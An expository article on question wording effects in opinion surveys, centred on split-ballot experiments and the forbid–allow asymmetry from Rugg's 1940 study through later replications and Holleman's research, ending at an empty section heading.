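# Question Wording Effects in Public Opinion Surveys

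## How a question wording experiment works

A question wording effect is a difference between the answers a public gives to two versions of a survey question. Pollsters have known about such effects almost since national polling began. In 1940, more Americans said that speeches against democracy should not be allowed than said they should be forbidden, and for decades far more have supported spending on "assistance to the poor" than on "welfare". These effects matter to anyone deciding which percentage to publish. A harder problem is that when a percentage depends on the wording, it is unclear what opinion it measures. Engineers who want to train AI systems on the public's stated attitudes face the same problem.

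Question wording experiments grew out of the polling business. From the mid-1930s, George Gallup, Elmo Roper and others sold national poll results on policy questions to newspapers and magazines. The results depended on how the questions were worded, so two firms that asked about the same issue in different words could publish conflicting figures. Because the firms already had interviewers in the field, testing a second version of a questionnaire cost little more than printing it. Hadley Cantril, a psychologist at Princeton, collected early experiments of this kind in *Gauging Public Opinion* (1944), and Stanley Payne turned the pollsters' experience into advice in *The Art of Asking Questions* (1951). In *The Science of Asking Questions*, Schaeffer and Presser (2003) treat Payne's book as the high point of this first wave of work. Interest then faded for about 25 years, except in acquiescence,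 the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content.

Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser made wording experiments systematic. Their 1981 book, *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, collected a long series of their experiments on wording, answer format and question order, several of which repeated items from the 1940s. According to Effortmark's *Book review* (2011), they also repeated their own experiments and often could not reproduce an effect that had looked compelling the first time.

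### Two versions, two random halves

In a split-ballot experiment, researchers randomly divide one sample into groups and give each group a different version of a question. The name comes from early pollsters, who called a questionnaire a ballot. Because assignment is random, the groups should be similar in age, party, temperament and every other respect, apart from chance differences. If their answers differ by more than chance would explain, the wording is responsible. Comparing two polls from different firms or months can't isolate the effect of wording, because the people, the news and the interviewers may differ too.

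In a hypothetical experiment, a pollster interviews 1,000 residents of a city that is considering a charge on cars entering the centre. A random 500 hear the charge called a "fee", and the other 500 hear it called a "tax". The pollster then compares the marginals for the two halves, meaning the share of respondents who give each answer, before any further breakdown by group.

| Answer | "Fee" (500 people) | "Tax" (500 people) |
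|---|---|---|
| Favour | 300 (60%) | 250 (50%) |
| Oppose | 170 (34%) | 200 (40%) |
| Don't know | 30 (6%) | 50 (10%) |

The wording effect on support is 60 − 50 = 10 percentage points. Its standard error, the typical size of the accidents of the draw, is

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 500 + 0.50 × 0.50 / 500) = √0.00098 ≈ 0.031,

or 3.1 points. A 95% confidence interval runs about two standard errors either way, from roughly 4 points to 16. If the two words made no difference at all, a gap this wide would turn up less than twice in a thousand such surveys.

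If the true difference were as small as 4 points, a survey of this size would reach the usual 5% level of significance only about one time in four, so a null result from 1,000 people is weak evidence that a wording is harmless. Leaving "don't know" answers out of the table also changes the result. Support becomes 64% against 56%, a gap of 8 points instead of 10.

Each respondent hears only one version of the question, so the experiment cannot show how any respondent would have answered the other. If support is ten points higher for a fee than for a tax, it could be that a tenth of the residents would support only the fee and nobody would support only the tax, or that a quarter would support only the fee and 15% only the tax. Asking everybody both versions tends to spoil the experiment, because people notice the repetition and may change their second answer to match their first.

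A split-ballot experiment cannot show which half of the sample gave the right answer. Answers to a factual question can, at least in principle, be checked against a record. For example, more people tell interviewers that they voted than the official returns allow, so researchers know which way the answers err. Opinions have no such record. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, point out that split ballots therefore test consistency and not validity. A large gap between the two halves is a warning that answers are sensitive to the form of the question, but it usually does not identify the better form.

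### From question to answer

Psychologists commonly divide answering a survey question into four steps. A respondent works out what the question means, recalls relevant information, uses it to form a judgment, and fits that judgment to one of the answers offered. Schaeffer and Presser combine recall and judgment into a single step, "retrieving or constructing an answer". A change in wording can affect any of these steps.

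At the first step, people may misunderstand what the question is about. Effortmark describes a British case from 2011 in which respondents to a local government survey were enthusiastic about "free schools". The term referred to a new way of setting up and governing schools, but respondents could understandably have thought it was about fees. People can misunderstand even plain words. Kalton and Schuman cite a test in which researchers asked viewers what proportion of their evening viewing time they spent on news programmes, and only one of 246 respondents knew how to work out a proportion.

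Wording also affects what people remember. People who hear "health practitioners" tend to think of physicians, the typical case, and may leave out a nurse they saw last month. Opinion questions bring to mind considerations, which are any reasons or associations a person has while answering. Two labels for the same policy can bring up different considerations in the same person, even if that person understands what the policy is.

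The respondent next forms a judgment, and the wording can change how much weight they give a consideration. Someone may already know that banning a speech restricts liberty, yet give that point more weight after the interviewer mentions freedom. Finally, the respondent has to fit the judgment to one of the permitted answers. Someone with a mildly unfavourable view may choose "oppose" if the only alternative is "favour", but "neither" if the list includes it.

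The steps overlap in practice. In a 1986 survey on important social changes, mentioned by Schaeffer and Presser, many people picked the invention of the computer when it was on a list of answers, but few named it when they had to answer in their own words. The list belongs to the final step, yet it evidently affected what people thought of or what they took the question to cover. A difference in marginals alone therefore does not show which step the wording affected. To find out, researchers have to add to the design, for example by asking respondents what they took a word to mean or by testing a third version of the question.

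### Four kinds of change

How surprising a wording effect ought to be depends on how the two versions are related.

The strictest comparison uses logical opposites. Forbidding a speech means not allowing it, so the share of people who say "yes, forbid" should equal the share who say "no, do not allow", apart from sampling error. Donald Rugg reported in 1941 that the two shares differed, which meant the answers could not all have come from settled opinions about the policy. Researchers usually call this result the forbid–allow asymmetry.

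A looser comparison uses different names for what may be the same thing, as with "welfare" and "assistance to the poor". If respondents think the two names cover different programmes or recipients, they can support one and not the other without contradicting themselves, and the gap in the marginals then partly reflects what the names mean to them. The "fee" and "tax" in the invented example are another such pair. A city treasurer might consider them the same charge, while a resident might think that fees pay for a service and taxes can be spent on anything.

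Other experiments keep the proposal the same and add a word or an argument. Schuman and Presser had interviewers ask whether an opponent of all churches and religion should "be allowed to speak" in the respondent's town, or "be allowed the freedom to speak". As Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022) observe in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, both versions convey the same information and call for the same decision, but the longer one makes it more obvious that a refusal takes away somebody's freedom. Some questions include a whole counterargument. Respondents who answer differently after hearing a reason are not necessarily confused, but giving a reason for only one side comes close to campaigning.

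Finally, researchers change the answer format. They may add a middle position or a don't-know filter, which explicitly offers "no opinion" or "don't know". They may also replace an agree-disagree statement with a choice between two statements. Some shift in answers is expected because the options differ. For example, more people choose a middle position when the question includes one than volunteer it when it does not. Researchers look at how large the shift is and whether the balance between the remaining answers changes too. Format effects can last for years. The General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, included one experiment on a don't-know filter and one on an agree-disagree item in 1974, and Schuman and Scott (1988), in *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments*, found that both effects generally appeared again in 1982.

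### Wording and question order

Question order can also change answers, even when the wording stays the same. In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let in Communist newspaper reporters to "send back to their papers the news as they see it". When this question came first, 37% said yes. Among respondents who were first asked whether a Communist country like Russia should let in American reporters, 73% said yes to admitting the Communist reporters. This 36-point difference is a question order effect. Hyman and Sheatsley split respondents at random, as in a wording experiment, but they varied the preceding question and kept the target question fixed.

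The standard explanation is a norm of evenhandedness. Most Americans wanted their own reporters admitted to Russia, and having said so, they found it awkward to refuse the other side the same right. According to Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, this happens only if respondents accept the norm, favour one party over the other, and don't think of the norm until the second question brings it up. The earlier question supplies a consideration that respondents then use in the judgment step.

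If that account is right, people should also withdraw a right from a group they like after refusing it to one they dislike. A 1947 experiment on political contributions fits this prediction. Support for letting labour unions contribute to campaigns was 23% when that question came first and 16% when it followed a question about businesses. Support for letting businesses contribute rose from about 13% to 24% when the union question came first. When Stark and colleagues repeated the experiment between 2013 and 2015, support for business contributions still shifted by about 4 to 6 points in the four countries, including the United States, where people favoured unions over businesses.

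Order effects also occur with questions that aren't about rival camps. The Journalist's Resource describes a 2014 American survey in which 86% agreed that it is sometimes acceptable for a parent to spank a child, but only 70% agreed if they had first answered a question about a man hitting a woman. Both halves of the sample in a wording experiment must therefore get the same questions beforehand, or the experimenter cannot tell the effect of the wording from the effect of the earlier questions.

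Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) later replicated the reporters experiment in *Investigating variation in replicability*, using 25 samples from the United States and 11 from other countries. It was part of a set of classic studies that 6,344 people took on computers. North Korea replaced Russia at the American sites, and researchers elsewhere chose a suitable country themselves. The effect was statistically significant in only 36% of the samples, although none showed a significant effect in the wrong direction. The pooled samples showed a clear effect of d = 0.30, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.23 to 0.37. Here d expresses a difference in standard deviations, and 0.30 amounts to about 15 percentage points when opinion is near an even split.

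Small samples can explain why these two findings seem to conflict. Many of the sites had only around 100 participants, or 50 per version, so the standard error of the difference between versions was about 10 points. With samples that small, a true effect of 15 points will be statistically significant only about one time in three. The same calculation for all 36 samples, based on their sizes, predicts about 14 significant results, and Klein and colleagues got 13. They also tested whether the effect differed between sites and found no more variation than chance would readily produce (p = .30).

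The size of the effect is less settled than its existence. The original result, 37% against 73%, works out at about d = 0.8, so the modern effect is well under half the old one. Klein and colleagues list the original as d = 0.16, which would mean that the effect has nearly doubled since 1948. A decline would fit with Schuman and Presser's 1980 repeat, in which the effect was already considerably smaller than in 1948, according to Stark and colleagues. The 36 samples were convenience samples, as Silber and colleagues note, and many were drawn from universities, so they can't show how large the effect would be in a national public today.

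## Forbidding and allowing speeches, 1940 to today

Donald Rugg's 1940 experiment on speeches against democracy is the classic test of two questions that are logical opposites. He split a sample of Americans at random. Half of them answered this question:

"Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?"

The other half answered this one:

"Do you think the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy?"

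In the figures Klein and colleagues use, 62% of one half of the sample said no to allowing the speeches, but only 46% of the other half said yes to forbidding them, even though the two halves should have been about equally opposed to the speeches.

Other accounts of the experiment give higher numbers. Frankovic, in *Forbid Or Allow?*, an article for CBS News, puts opposition at 75% on the "allow" question and 54% on the "forbid" question. Both sets of figures can be right if the higher one leaves out people who had no opinion. In that case 62% of everyone is the same group as 75% of those who gave an answer, and the share who answered the "allow" question was

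0.62 / 0.75 ≈ 0.83,

which leaves about 17% with no opinion. For the "forbid" question the share was

0.46 / 0.54 ≈ 0.85,

which leaves about 15%. The remaining answers follow by subtraction.

| | "Allow" question | "Forbid" question |
|---|---|---|
| Against the speeches | 62% | 46% |
| In favour of permitting them | 21% | 39% |
| No opinion | 17% | 15% |

Rounding in the original percentages could put the calculated ones off by a point or two.

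Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh (2013), in *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions*, describe the same result in terms of permission, with people 21 points more likely to say no to "forbid" than yes to "allow". Their figure also excludes people with no opinion. Of the rest, 46% would not forbid the speeches and 25% would allow them. The gap is the same when measured by opposition, since 75% would not allow the speeches and 54% would forbid them. If people with no opinion are included, the gap is 16 points measured by opposition and 18 measured by permission. The two measures differ because slightly more people had no opinion about allowing the speeches than about forbidding them.

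Leaving out the don't-knows also changes what a newspaper could report. If it had asked only about allowing the speeches, it could report a clear majority against them whether or not it counted the don't-knows. If it had asked only about forbidding them, it would find no majority on either side with the don't-knows counted, but a majority against the speeches without them.

The gap is too large to attribute to chance. Even with only 500 people in each half, 16 points would be about five standard errors. People without an opinion could in principle account for most of the gap, but only if they leaned toward allowing the speeches on one question and toward forbidding them on the other, and it is hard to see why they would. If they had all said yes to whichever question they were asked, opposition would have been 62% on "allow" and 61% on "forbid".

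In a 1941 article, Rugg suggested that "forbid" makes the threat to civil liberties more apparent. *It Depends How You Ask*, a Macmillan textbook figure, quotes the remark. Rugg's experiment could not test this idea because it varied only the verb and covered only one topic.

### Later surveys in the United States, West Germany and New Zealand

Schuman and Presser used "forbid" and "allow" again in American surveys in the 1970s and reported the results in their 1981 book. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, a recent Polish paper, counts those surveys and work from West Germany as confirmations of Rugg's result.

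In West Germany, Hans Hippler and Norbert Schwarz ran four experiments with a total of 1,008 adults, which they described in *Not forbidding isn't allowing* (1986). People tended to answer no whether they were asked about forbidding something or allowing it, so more of them declined to allow it than wanted to forbid it. Hippler and Schwarz attributed this to respondents who were indifferent to the issue.

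These experiments made it much less likely that the asymmetry was peculiar to the English word "forbid", but they are less useful for estimating how large the asymmetry is. If the four experiments were equally large, each version of a question went to only about 126 people, and the standard error of a difference near an even split would be about 6 points. An experiment that small can easily miss a gap of 10 points.

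By the late 1980s researchers were asking whether the wording effect was stable. Waterplas, Billiet and Loosveldt (1988) raised that question in the subtitle of their Dutch article, *The Forbid-Not Allow Asymmetry*, which started from the American and West German results.

Philip Gendall and Janet Hoek tested the two verbs in New Zealand in 1989, using statements instead of questions and a more specific kind of speech. Frankovic reports that 13% agreed that "the law should allow public speeches which promote racism", while 31% disagreed that the law should forbid them. Tolerance for racist speeches was therefore more than twice as high with "forbid" as with "allow". The 18-point gap is close to Rugg's, even though the country, decade and type of speech differed.

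The format of the New Zealand question makes the result more convincing. Respondents reacted to statements, so acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of content, could have affected their answers. But acquiescence would have raised the share who accepted the "allow" statement (13%) and lowered the share who rejected the "forbid" statement (31%). It cannot have produced the gap between these figures because it would have narrowed it.

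Frankovic notes that similar differences have also appeared on some questions that offered a scale of answers instead of a choice between yes and no. People who dislike being pushed to one side can choose a moderate position on a scale, so the differences found there do not come only from the lack of a middle answer.

### Communist speakers and interracial marriage in 1989

In 1989 the General Social Survey compared "forbid" and "allow" in questions on two topics, and the choice of verb made a much larger difference on one than on the other. Frankovic reports that 34% would forbid a speech by an "admitted communist" and 35% would not allow it, a difference that was not significant. When Americans were asked about "marriages between blacks and whites", 19% said the law should forbid them, but 32% said the law should not allow them.

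| Topic | "Allow" version | "Forbid" version | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches against democracy, US, 1940, everyone counted | 62% against | 46% against | 16 |
| Speeches against democracy, US, 1940, don't-knows left out | 75% against | 54% against | 21 |
| Speeches promoting racism, New Zealand, 1989 | 13% in favour | 31% in favour | 18 |
| Speech by an admitted communist, US, 1989 | 35% against | 34% against | 1 |
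| Interracial marriage, US, 1989 | 32% against | 19% against | 13 |

Anyone who published only one of the marriage figures would have reported that about one in three respondents opposed interracial marriage if the question used "allow", or about one in five if it used "forbid". A survey that switched from "allow" to "forbid" between years would have shown opposition falling by 13 points even if nobody had changed their mind.

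Sampling error is unlikely to explain the contrast between the topics. If about 500 people answered each version, the standard error of the marriage gap would be just under 3 points, so a gap of 13 points would be almost five standard errors. The confidence interval for the communist question would run from about 5 points in the unusual direction to 7 points in the usual one, so a small asymmetry could have gone undetected there, but not one as large as the marriage gap. The two gaps differ by 12 points, or roughly three standard errors if the experiments are independent.

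Frankovic takes the null result on communists as a sign that Rugg's experiment might come out differently if repeated. That is possible, but the result does not show that the public had stopped responding to the wording, because Rugg had not asked about communists and the two surveys therefore differ in topic as well as date. The choice of verb still made a 13-point difference in the later survey when the topic was marriage.

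The asymmetry is not specific to questions about speech, since it appeared for interracial marriage but not for the communist speaker. It also does not depend simply on how popular a restriction is. The verb made a large difference both for a popular restriction in New Zealand, where only 13% would allow racist speeches, and for an unpopular one in the United States, where only 19% would forbid interracial marriage.

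One remaining difference is that the communist question concerned a speech by a particular kind of person, while the others concerned a whole class of speeches or marriages. People may also have had firmer views about communists after four decades of the Cold War. Two experiments cannot separate these possibilities. To separate them, a survey would have to ask about several topics using both "forbid" and "allow" and measure how strongly people held their views.

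### The Many Labs test

The largest test of the two verbs is also the hardest to interpret. Klein and colleagues included Rugg's questions in Many Labs, the 2013 project that also repeated the reporters experiment. Its 36 samples came from ten countries, and participants answered in English or one of six translations. The researchers replaced "the United States" with the name of each sample's country. They checked three of the translations by having them translated back into English.

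Participants completed the studies in random order, except for one on attitudes to mathematics, which always came last. Klein and colleagues found no sign that a study's position in the session changed its effect. An earlier question about reporters or patriotism is therefore unlikely to explain the answers about speeches.

The published effect is very large. With all participants pooled, d was 1.96 (99% confidence interval 1.88 to 2.04). When each sample counted equally, d was 1.87 (1.58 to 2.16). The effect was significant in the expected direction in 35 of the 36 samples (97%). Klein and colleagues list Rugg's original effect as 0.65 and conclude that his study underestimated the effect.

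This number is probably not the forbid–allow asymmetry. The test statistic was a chi-square of 3,088.7 for 6,292 people. A chi-square can be converted into phi, a correlation for tables with two rows and two columns, and phi can be converted into d:

φ = √(3,088.7 / 6,292) ≈ 0.70

d = 2φ / √(1 − φ²) ≈ 1.96

The result matches the published effect. With two halves of about equal size, a phi of 0.70 requires a difference of 66 to 70 points between them. If that were the gap between "not allow" and "forbid", about 85% of participants would have refused to allow speeches against democracy and only about 15% would have forbidden them. That gap would be more than three times the larger version of Rugg's.

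A more ordinary explanation is that the analysis compared "yes" answers in the two halves. Suppose 85% said yes to allowing the speeches and 15% said yes to forbidding them. The "yes" answers would differ by 70 points, but opposition to the speeches would be 15% in both halves, so the verb would have had no effect. If the analysis did compare "yes" answers, the same chi-square is compatible with any asymmetry from 34 points in Rugg's direction to 34 points in the opposite direction.

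The value listed for the original study, 0.65, supports this reading. Among people with an opinion in Rugg's data, 25% said yes to "allow" and 54% said yes to "forbid", which gives a d of about 0.6. The asymmetry itself, between the 75% who said no to "allow" and the 54% who said yes to "forbid", gives a d of only about 0.45, or about 0.3 if the don't-knows are included.

If so, the apparent growth from 0.65 to 1.96 does not show whether the verb matters more than it did in 1940. It could reflect a difference in opinion, since most of Rugg's respondents opposed the speeches, while most participants in 2013 may well have been willing to permit them. Silber and colleagues cite the 36 samples as evidence that Rugg's wording effect is robust. The asymmetry may be present in the answers, but the published effect size does not establish it. Klein and colleagues have made their data public, so anyone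 can check by comparing the share of participants who chose "not allow" with the share who chose "forbid."

About three quarters of the variation in effect size across the samples was beyond what chance would produce (I² = 0.756). The American samples differed from the others, but country accounted for only about 1% of the variance. Whether people took part online or in a laboratory made no detectable difference. The effect size may reflect "yes" answers, in which case the sites may have differed mainly in how willing their participants were to permit speeches against democracy.

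The participants were the same convenience samples as in the reporters experiment. Their mean age was 26 and 64% were women, according to *Data from investigating variation in replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014). More than a third came from two American online sources, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks and the volunteers of Project Implicit, a research website.

### Forbid and allow in persuasion

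Recent work has moved from studying single answers to studying how people respond to arguments. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* describes three experiments with 655 participants in total. In one, 151 people with a mean age of 23 gave their attitude towards either forbidding or allowing barbecues in public parks, read arguments on both sides, and then gave their attitude again. The other experiments also covered genetically modified organisms and euthanasia.

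In all three experiments, people who started with "forbid" moved further from their initial position than people who started with "allow". One possible reason, from the third experiment, is that participants gave more similar ratings to arguments for and against their own view when the wording was "forbid".

The main outcome in these experiments was a change in attitude, not the share of people on each side, so they do not repeat Rugg's test. At least one relied on students. They still raise the possibility that the verb affects both people's initial answers and how their opinions change during a campaign, which a single poll cannot detect.

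A wording effect would matter for referendums, where officials have to choose one wording for everybody. In September 2018, voters in the Swiss canton of St. Gallen approved a ban on covering one's face in public. The ballot could instead have asked whether to allow face coverings. Since every voter faced the same proposal, the result cannot show whether using "allow" would have changed it.

### The gap to expect on a new topic

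Bregje Holleman, a Dutch linguist, has done the most to combine the results. In *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (1999), she added two experiments, on environmental issues and ethnic groups. That year she also published a meta-analysis, or statistical summary, of the earlier experiments. Kamoen and colleagues report that the meta-analysis showed a large average effect in Rugg's direction, which held across different questions.

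According to Kamoen and colleagues, it also found that the size of the effect differs greatly from study to study, and that in some studies more people are willing to forbid something than are unwilling to allow it. The communist speaker is therefore not the only exception to the usual pattern. If topics differ this much, the average effect across them is a poor predictor of the effect for a new topic.

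With many pairs of opposites, people usually tend to agree with whichever statement they hear. Kamoen and colleagues describe a 1967 study in which people heard either that advertising leads to better products or that it leads to poorer ones. For most items, people were more likely to agree with the positive statement than to disagree with the negative one. With forbid–allow questions, too many people tend to say no to both versions, so a pollster cannot apply one correction for agreement to every pair of opposites.

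Kamoen and colleagues tested how far a tendency to say no extends beyond the verbs "forbid" and "allow". They ran twelve experiments in Dutch, each with about 200 people who read a text and then rated it. Five of thirteen adjective pairs showed the same pattern as the verbs. For example, readers rated a text as more personal when asked whether it was impersonal than when asked whether it was personal. The difference averaged 0.59 points on a scale of about seven points, but varied considerably between experiments. The other eight pairs showed no reliable difference of this kind.

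For a new question about a public policy, the safest expectation is that "allow" will produce more opposition than "forbid". The national results with published percentages suggest a gap of about 13 to 21 points when the effect is clearly present, but the gap can be close to zero, as it was for the 1989 communist question. Knowing that a question is about free speech does not help much in predicting the gap, because both the best-known gap and the clearest failure to find one came from free speech questions. A pollster who needs to know how much the verb matters on a particular issue has to test both wordings.

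## Why some people will neither forbid nor allow

Rugg's figures imply that many Americans would have said no to both of his questions. Among people with an opinion, 75% would not allow speeches against democracy and 46% would not forbid them. Those shares add up to 121%, so if the two halves of the sample were alike, at least 21% of these people would have said no to both. The share would be higher if some people would have said yes to both.

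Researchers have proposed four explanations for this contradictory pair of answers, each with its own prediction.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| "Forbid" sounds harsh and "allow" sounds like approval | The gap is peculiar to these verbs and appears on most topics |
| People without a firm view say no to both | The gap disappears when researchers leave out indifferent people |
| The two verbs bring up different attitudes | Answers to "forbid" and "allow" go together less closely than answers to the same question asked twice |
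| People translate one attitude differently into "yes" and "no" | Answers to the two verbs go together just as closely, and any extra effort comes after people have understood the question |

The effect is often explained by the tone of the verbs, but it is less specific to "forbid" and "allow" than that explanation implies. Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues note in *Positive vs. Negative* (2016) that researchers have found the same pattern with "restrict" and "leave free", and with many pairs of adjectives. They attribute it to a general negativity bias. Negative words are rarer and more extreme than their positive opposites, so answering yes to "bad" commits a person to more than answering no to "good". This makes the tone explanation similar to the last one in the table, since a harsh word could be why people with a given opinion hesitate to say yes.

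### Indifferent respondents

Hippler and Schwarz's explanation is indifference, and it is easiest to follow in their experiment about spreading salt to melt snow on streets. A resident with no opinion on road salt has no reason to want a ban, so he would say no if an interviewer asked whether the city should forbid it. He also has no reason to support its use, so he would say no if asked whether the city should allow it.

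Each answer is a reasonable reaction to the act that the question names. The two answers conflict only when the respondent considers that, without a ban, the trucks will go on spreading salt. The explanation therefore depends on people judging the act itself and neglecting the consequences of not doing it.

This explanation also predicts the size of the gap between the two versions of the question. Suppose 40% of residents want to forbid salt, 40% want to allow it, and 20% do not care and say no to either question. Then 60% will oppose salt when asked whether to allow it, but only 40% when asked whether to forbid it. The 20-point gap equals the share of indifferent people. Without them, both versions would show 50% opposition.

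Krosnick and Schuman (1988), in *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, describe the forbid/allow asymmetry in the road salt experiment as occurring mainly among indifferent respondents. Holleman and colleagues report that it disappears when the analysis excludes them. But the result may be an artefact of the method, as Hippler and Schwarz themselves suggested. Excluding indifferent respondents also shrank already small samples, so a remaining asymmetry could easily have gone undetected.

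### People who are sure of their opinion

If indifference explains the asymmetry, people with firm views should give consistent answers to both questions. Pollsters had long assumed this. Payne wrote in 1951 that wording should have little effect on people with strong convictions.

Krosnick and Schuman tested the assumption with Rugg's questions in a national telephone survey in December 1983. After answering, respondents said whether they were very certain of their feelings about such speeches or found the issue difficult to decide.

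| | Would not allow | Would forbid | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very certain | 31.3% | 14.3% | 17.0 |
| A difficult issue | 43.1% | 24.5% | 18.6 |

The gap was almost as large among people who were certain as among those who were not. With about 500 respondents in all, the survey was too small to reliably detect a 10-point difference between the two gaps. But the 17-point gap among people who were certain is more than three standard errors from zero, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Indifference could explain it only if about a sixth of the people who called themselves very certain did not care about the issue.

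Krosnick and Schuman repeated the experiment in April 1984 with a five-point answer scale, and this time they asked how strongly people felt. The gap was 21.7 points among those with stronger feelings and practically zero among the rest, the opposite of what they had expected. They were sceptical of the reversal because the results of the two experiments differed so sharply. Both the answer scale and the measure of strength had changed between the surveys, so the cause of the difference is hard to identify.

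These two experiments were among 27 that Krosnick and Schuman reported, using surveys from 1974 to 1984. The others varied the order of questions or answers, added a counterargument, offered a middle position, or turned a choice into an agree-disagree statement. On average, the effects among people with strong and weak attitudes differed by 0.4 points (p = .82). The one consistent exception was the middle position, which attracted people with weak attitudes more than those with strong attitudes, by about 17 points.

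A single experiment could have suggested that question order has a larger effect on people who find an issue difficult. In August 1979, changing the order of two abortion questions shifted answers by 28 points among these people, but by only 10 among those who were certain. Krosnick and Schuman then ran three more experiments on abortion and one on trade with Japan, and the pattern did not recur in any of them. They attributed the first result to chance.

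Krosnick and Schuman's respondents rated their certainty after answering the question, so its wording might have influenced who called themselves certain. The two versions produced similar distributions of attitude strength in 28 of 32 comparisons, which makes this less likely but still possible. Krosnick and Schuman also allow that indifference may differ enough from uncertainty for both their results and Hippler and Schwarz's to be valid. For example, someone can care a great deal about free speech and still find a particular case hard to decide.

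Later evidence on attitude strength is just as mixed. According to Holleman and colleagues, Holleman found no relation between the asymmetry and several measures of how strongly people held their attitudes, while Narayan and Krosnick found it mainly among people with less education.

During the 2014 municipal elections in Utrecht, Holleman and colleagues ran an experiment on a voting advice application, a website that compares a user's opinions with the parties' positions. Its 31,112 users saw randomly assigned versions of statements, for example that the most polluting cars "should be allowed in" or "should be banned from" the city centre. Across six statements of this type, the negative wording made answers only slightly more favourable (3.08 versus 3.03 on a five-point scale). The effect varied greatly between statements and was sometimes reversed.

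The effect was also larger among users with less political sophistication, measured by combining education with interest in politics. It was about 0.15 of a scale point in the least sophisticated group and 0.02 in the most sophisticated. Holleman and colleagues treat sophistication as a sign of attitude strength, but when they analysed its two parts separately, only education made a significant difference. This supports the idea that some people overlook what follows from not forbidding something, since education may help people work that out. It is weaker evidence on whether those people are indifferent.

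### One attitude or two

Holleman's meta-analysis, *Wording Effects in Survey Research* (1999), also examined why the size of the gap varies so much. Part of the variation depended on how complex the issue was in combination with how the question was written. She took this as a sign that attitude strength matters after all. But she compared questions, while Krosnick and Schuman compared people who had answered the same question. A complicated issue could widen the gap for everyone, including people who are sure of their view, so the two findings do not contradict each other.

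She then tested whether the two wordings measure the same attitude. "Forbid" might lead people to judge censorship, while "allow" leads them to judge the speeches themselves. An ordinary split ballot cannot test this because each person answers only one version, so researchers cannot see whether people who are tolerant on one question are also tolerant on the other.

Even if both questions measure one attitude, the answers will not correlate perfectly, because people misread words, hesitate and click the wrong box. Holleman's test allows for such errors. It rests on a simple model in which F is a person's answer to the "forbid" question, A is the answer to the "allow" question, scored in the same direction, and T is the person's attitude:

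F = a + bT + e

A = c + dT + u

Here e and u are random errors. The constants a, b, c and d can differ, so one verb may produce more tolerant answers than the other. If the same T appears in both equations, the questions are congeneric, meaning that they measure the same thing on possibly different scales. To check, the researcher divides the correlation between the two questions by the highest value that random error permits:

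corrected r = r(F, A) / √(r(F, F′) × r(A, A′))

Suppose people answer both questions twice, and their two answers correlate at 0.80 for "forbid" and 0.60 for "allow." If both questions measured a single attitude, the "forbid" and "allow" answers would correlate at √(0.80 × 0.60), or about 0.69. If the observed correlation were only 0.45, the correlation corrected for unreliable answers would be 0.45/0.69, or about 0.65, and the two questions would be measuring partly different attitudes.

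Holleman applied the test in her experiments on environmental issues and ethnic groups, and the questions were congeneric in both. After correction for error, "forbid" and "allow" answers correlated as closely as two answers to the same question, as Kamoen, Holleman and colleagues explain in *Agree or Disagree?* (2011). Holleman concluded that people consult the same attitude whichever verb is used, and that the difference arises later, when they fit that attitude to the answer options.

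The test is strong evidence against two separate attitudes, but it does not fully establish her conclusion, because a correlation stays the same if everyone shifts by the same amount. If "forbid" reminded all respondents of free speech and made them all more tolerant by the same amount, only the constant a would change, and the answers would still pass the test. Rugg's suggestion about civil liberties could therefore still be correct in this form.

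### What "yes" and "no" mean

If people with the same attitude answer the forbid and allow questions differently, "no, do not allow" must mean something different to them from "yes, forbid". *The Meanings of 'Yes' and 'No'* (Holleman, 2006) investigated those meanings in ten experiments. The leading hypothesis was that people with moderate opinions answer "no" to either question because they find both "yes, forbid" and "yes, allow" too extreme. This turned out to be only part of the explanation.

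Holleman also found that answers to "allow" questions have less well-defined meanings than answers to "forbid" questions. For example, someone who says the government should forbid a speech evidently wants a ban, while someone who says the government should not allow it may want a ban or may only mean that officials should not endorse it.

She concluded that the two questions are equally valid, since they measure the same attitude, but that "allow" questions are less homogeneous measures of it. This is a modest reason for a researcher who wants to compare people's attitudes to prefer "forbid". It doesn't help a newspaper that wants to report how many people oppose something, because a question can rank people accurately from most to least tolerant without showing where opposition begins. The weakness of "allow" also does not necessarily extend to positive wording in general. In their 2013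 experiments on text ratings, Kamoen and colleagues obtained reliable answers with positive wording, negative wording, and questions that named both poles.

### Answering times and eye movements

If the difference arises when people choose an answer, it should show in how long they take to choose. Chessa and Holleman (2007), in *Answering attitudinal questions*, recorded response times in a questionnaire on medical and ethical issues. Respondents took equally long to read both versions of a question, but longer to choose an answer when the question contained "forbid".

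Chessa and Holleman also built a mathematical model of the process, fitted it to the answers to the "allow" questions, and checked how well different versions predicted the answers to the "forbid" questions. The version they chose has a higher response threshold for "forbid", so it takes more to bring a person to an answer. This version reproduced both the slower responses and the gap in the answers, and the size of the gap depended on the person and the issue.

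With the timing method, respondents saw the question and the possible answers separately, so they could not look back at the question while choosing, as people often do. Kamoen and colleagues removed that restriction in 2011 by tracking the eye movements of 28 people, most of them students, during an online survey about Dutch smoking policy. The survey used "forbid" and "allow" along with pairs such as "good" and "bad".

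People took the same time to read a question the first time whether its wording was positive or negative, but they went back to negative questions more often. In one group of yes-no questions, they reread 39% of the positive versions and 52% of the negative ones. In another group, the figures were 41% and 66%. Answers also differed between the two wordings, by 4 points in the first group and 12 in the second.

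With five-point scales, one group of questions had a wording effect but no significant difference in rereading, while another had more rereading of the negative versions but no wording effect. People may reread because they find it harder to fit their opinion to the answer options, but that difficulty does not always change which answer they choose.

A later eye-tracking study, *Why are negative questions difficult to answer?*, found that negative words do take slightly longer to read at first. The 2011 experiment may have missed this delay because it timed whole questions rather than single words. The larger differences again came in rereading, and were greatest when people answered no to a negative question. Some of that extra effort may be due to logic alone, since "no, it should not be forbidden" is a double negative.

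### The communist speaker

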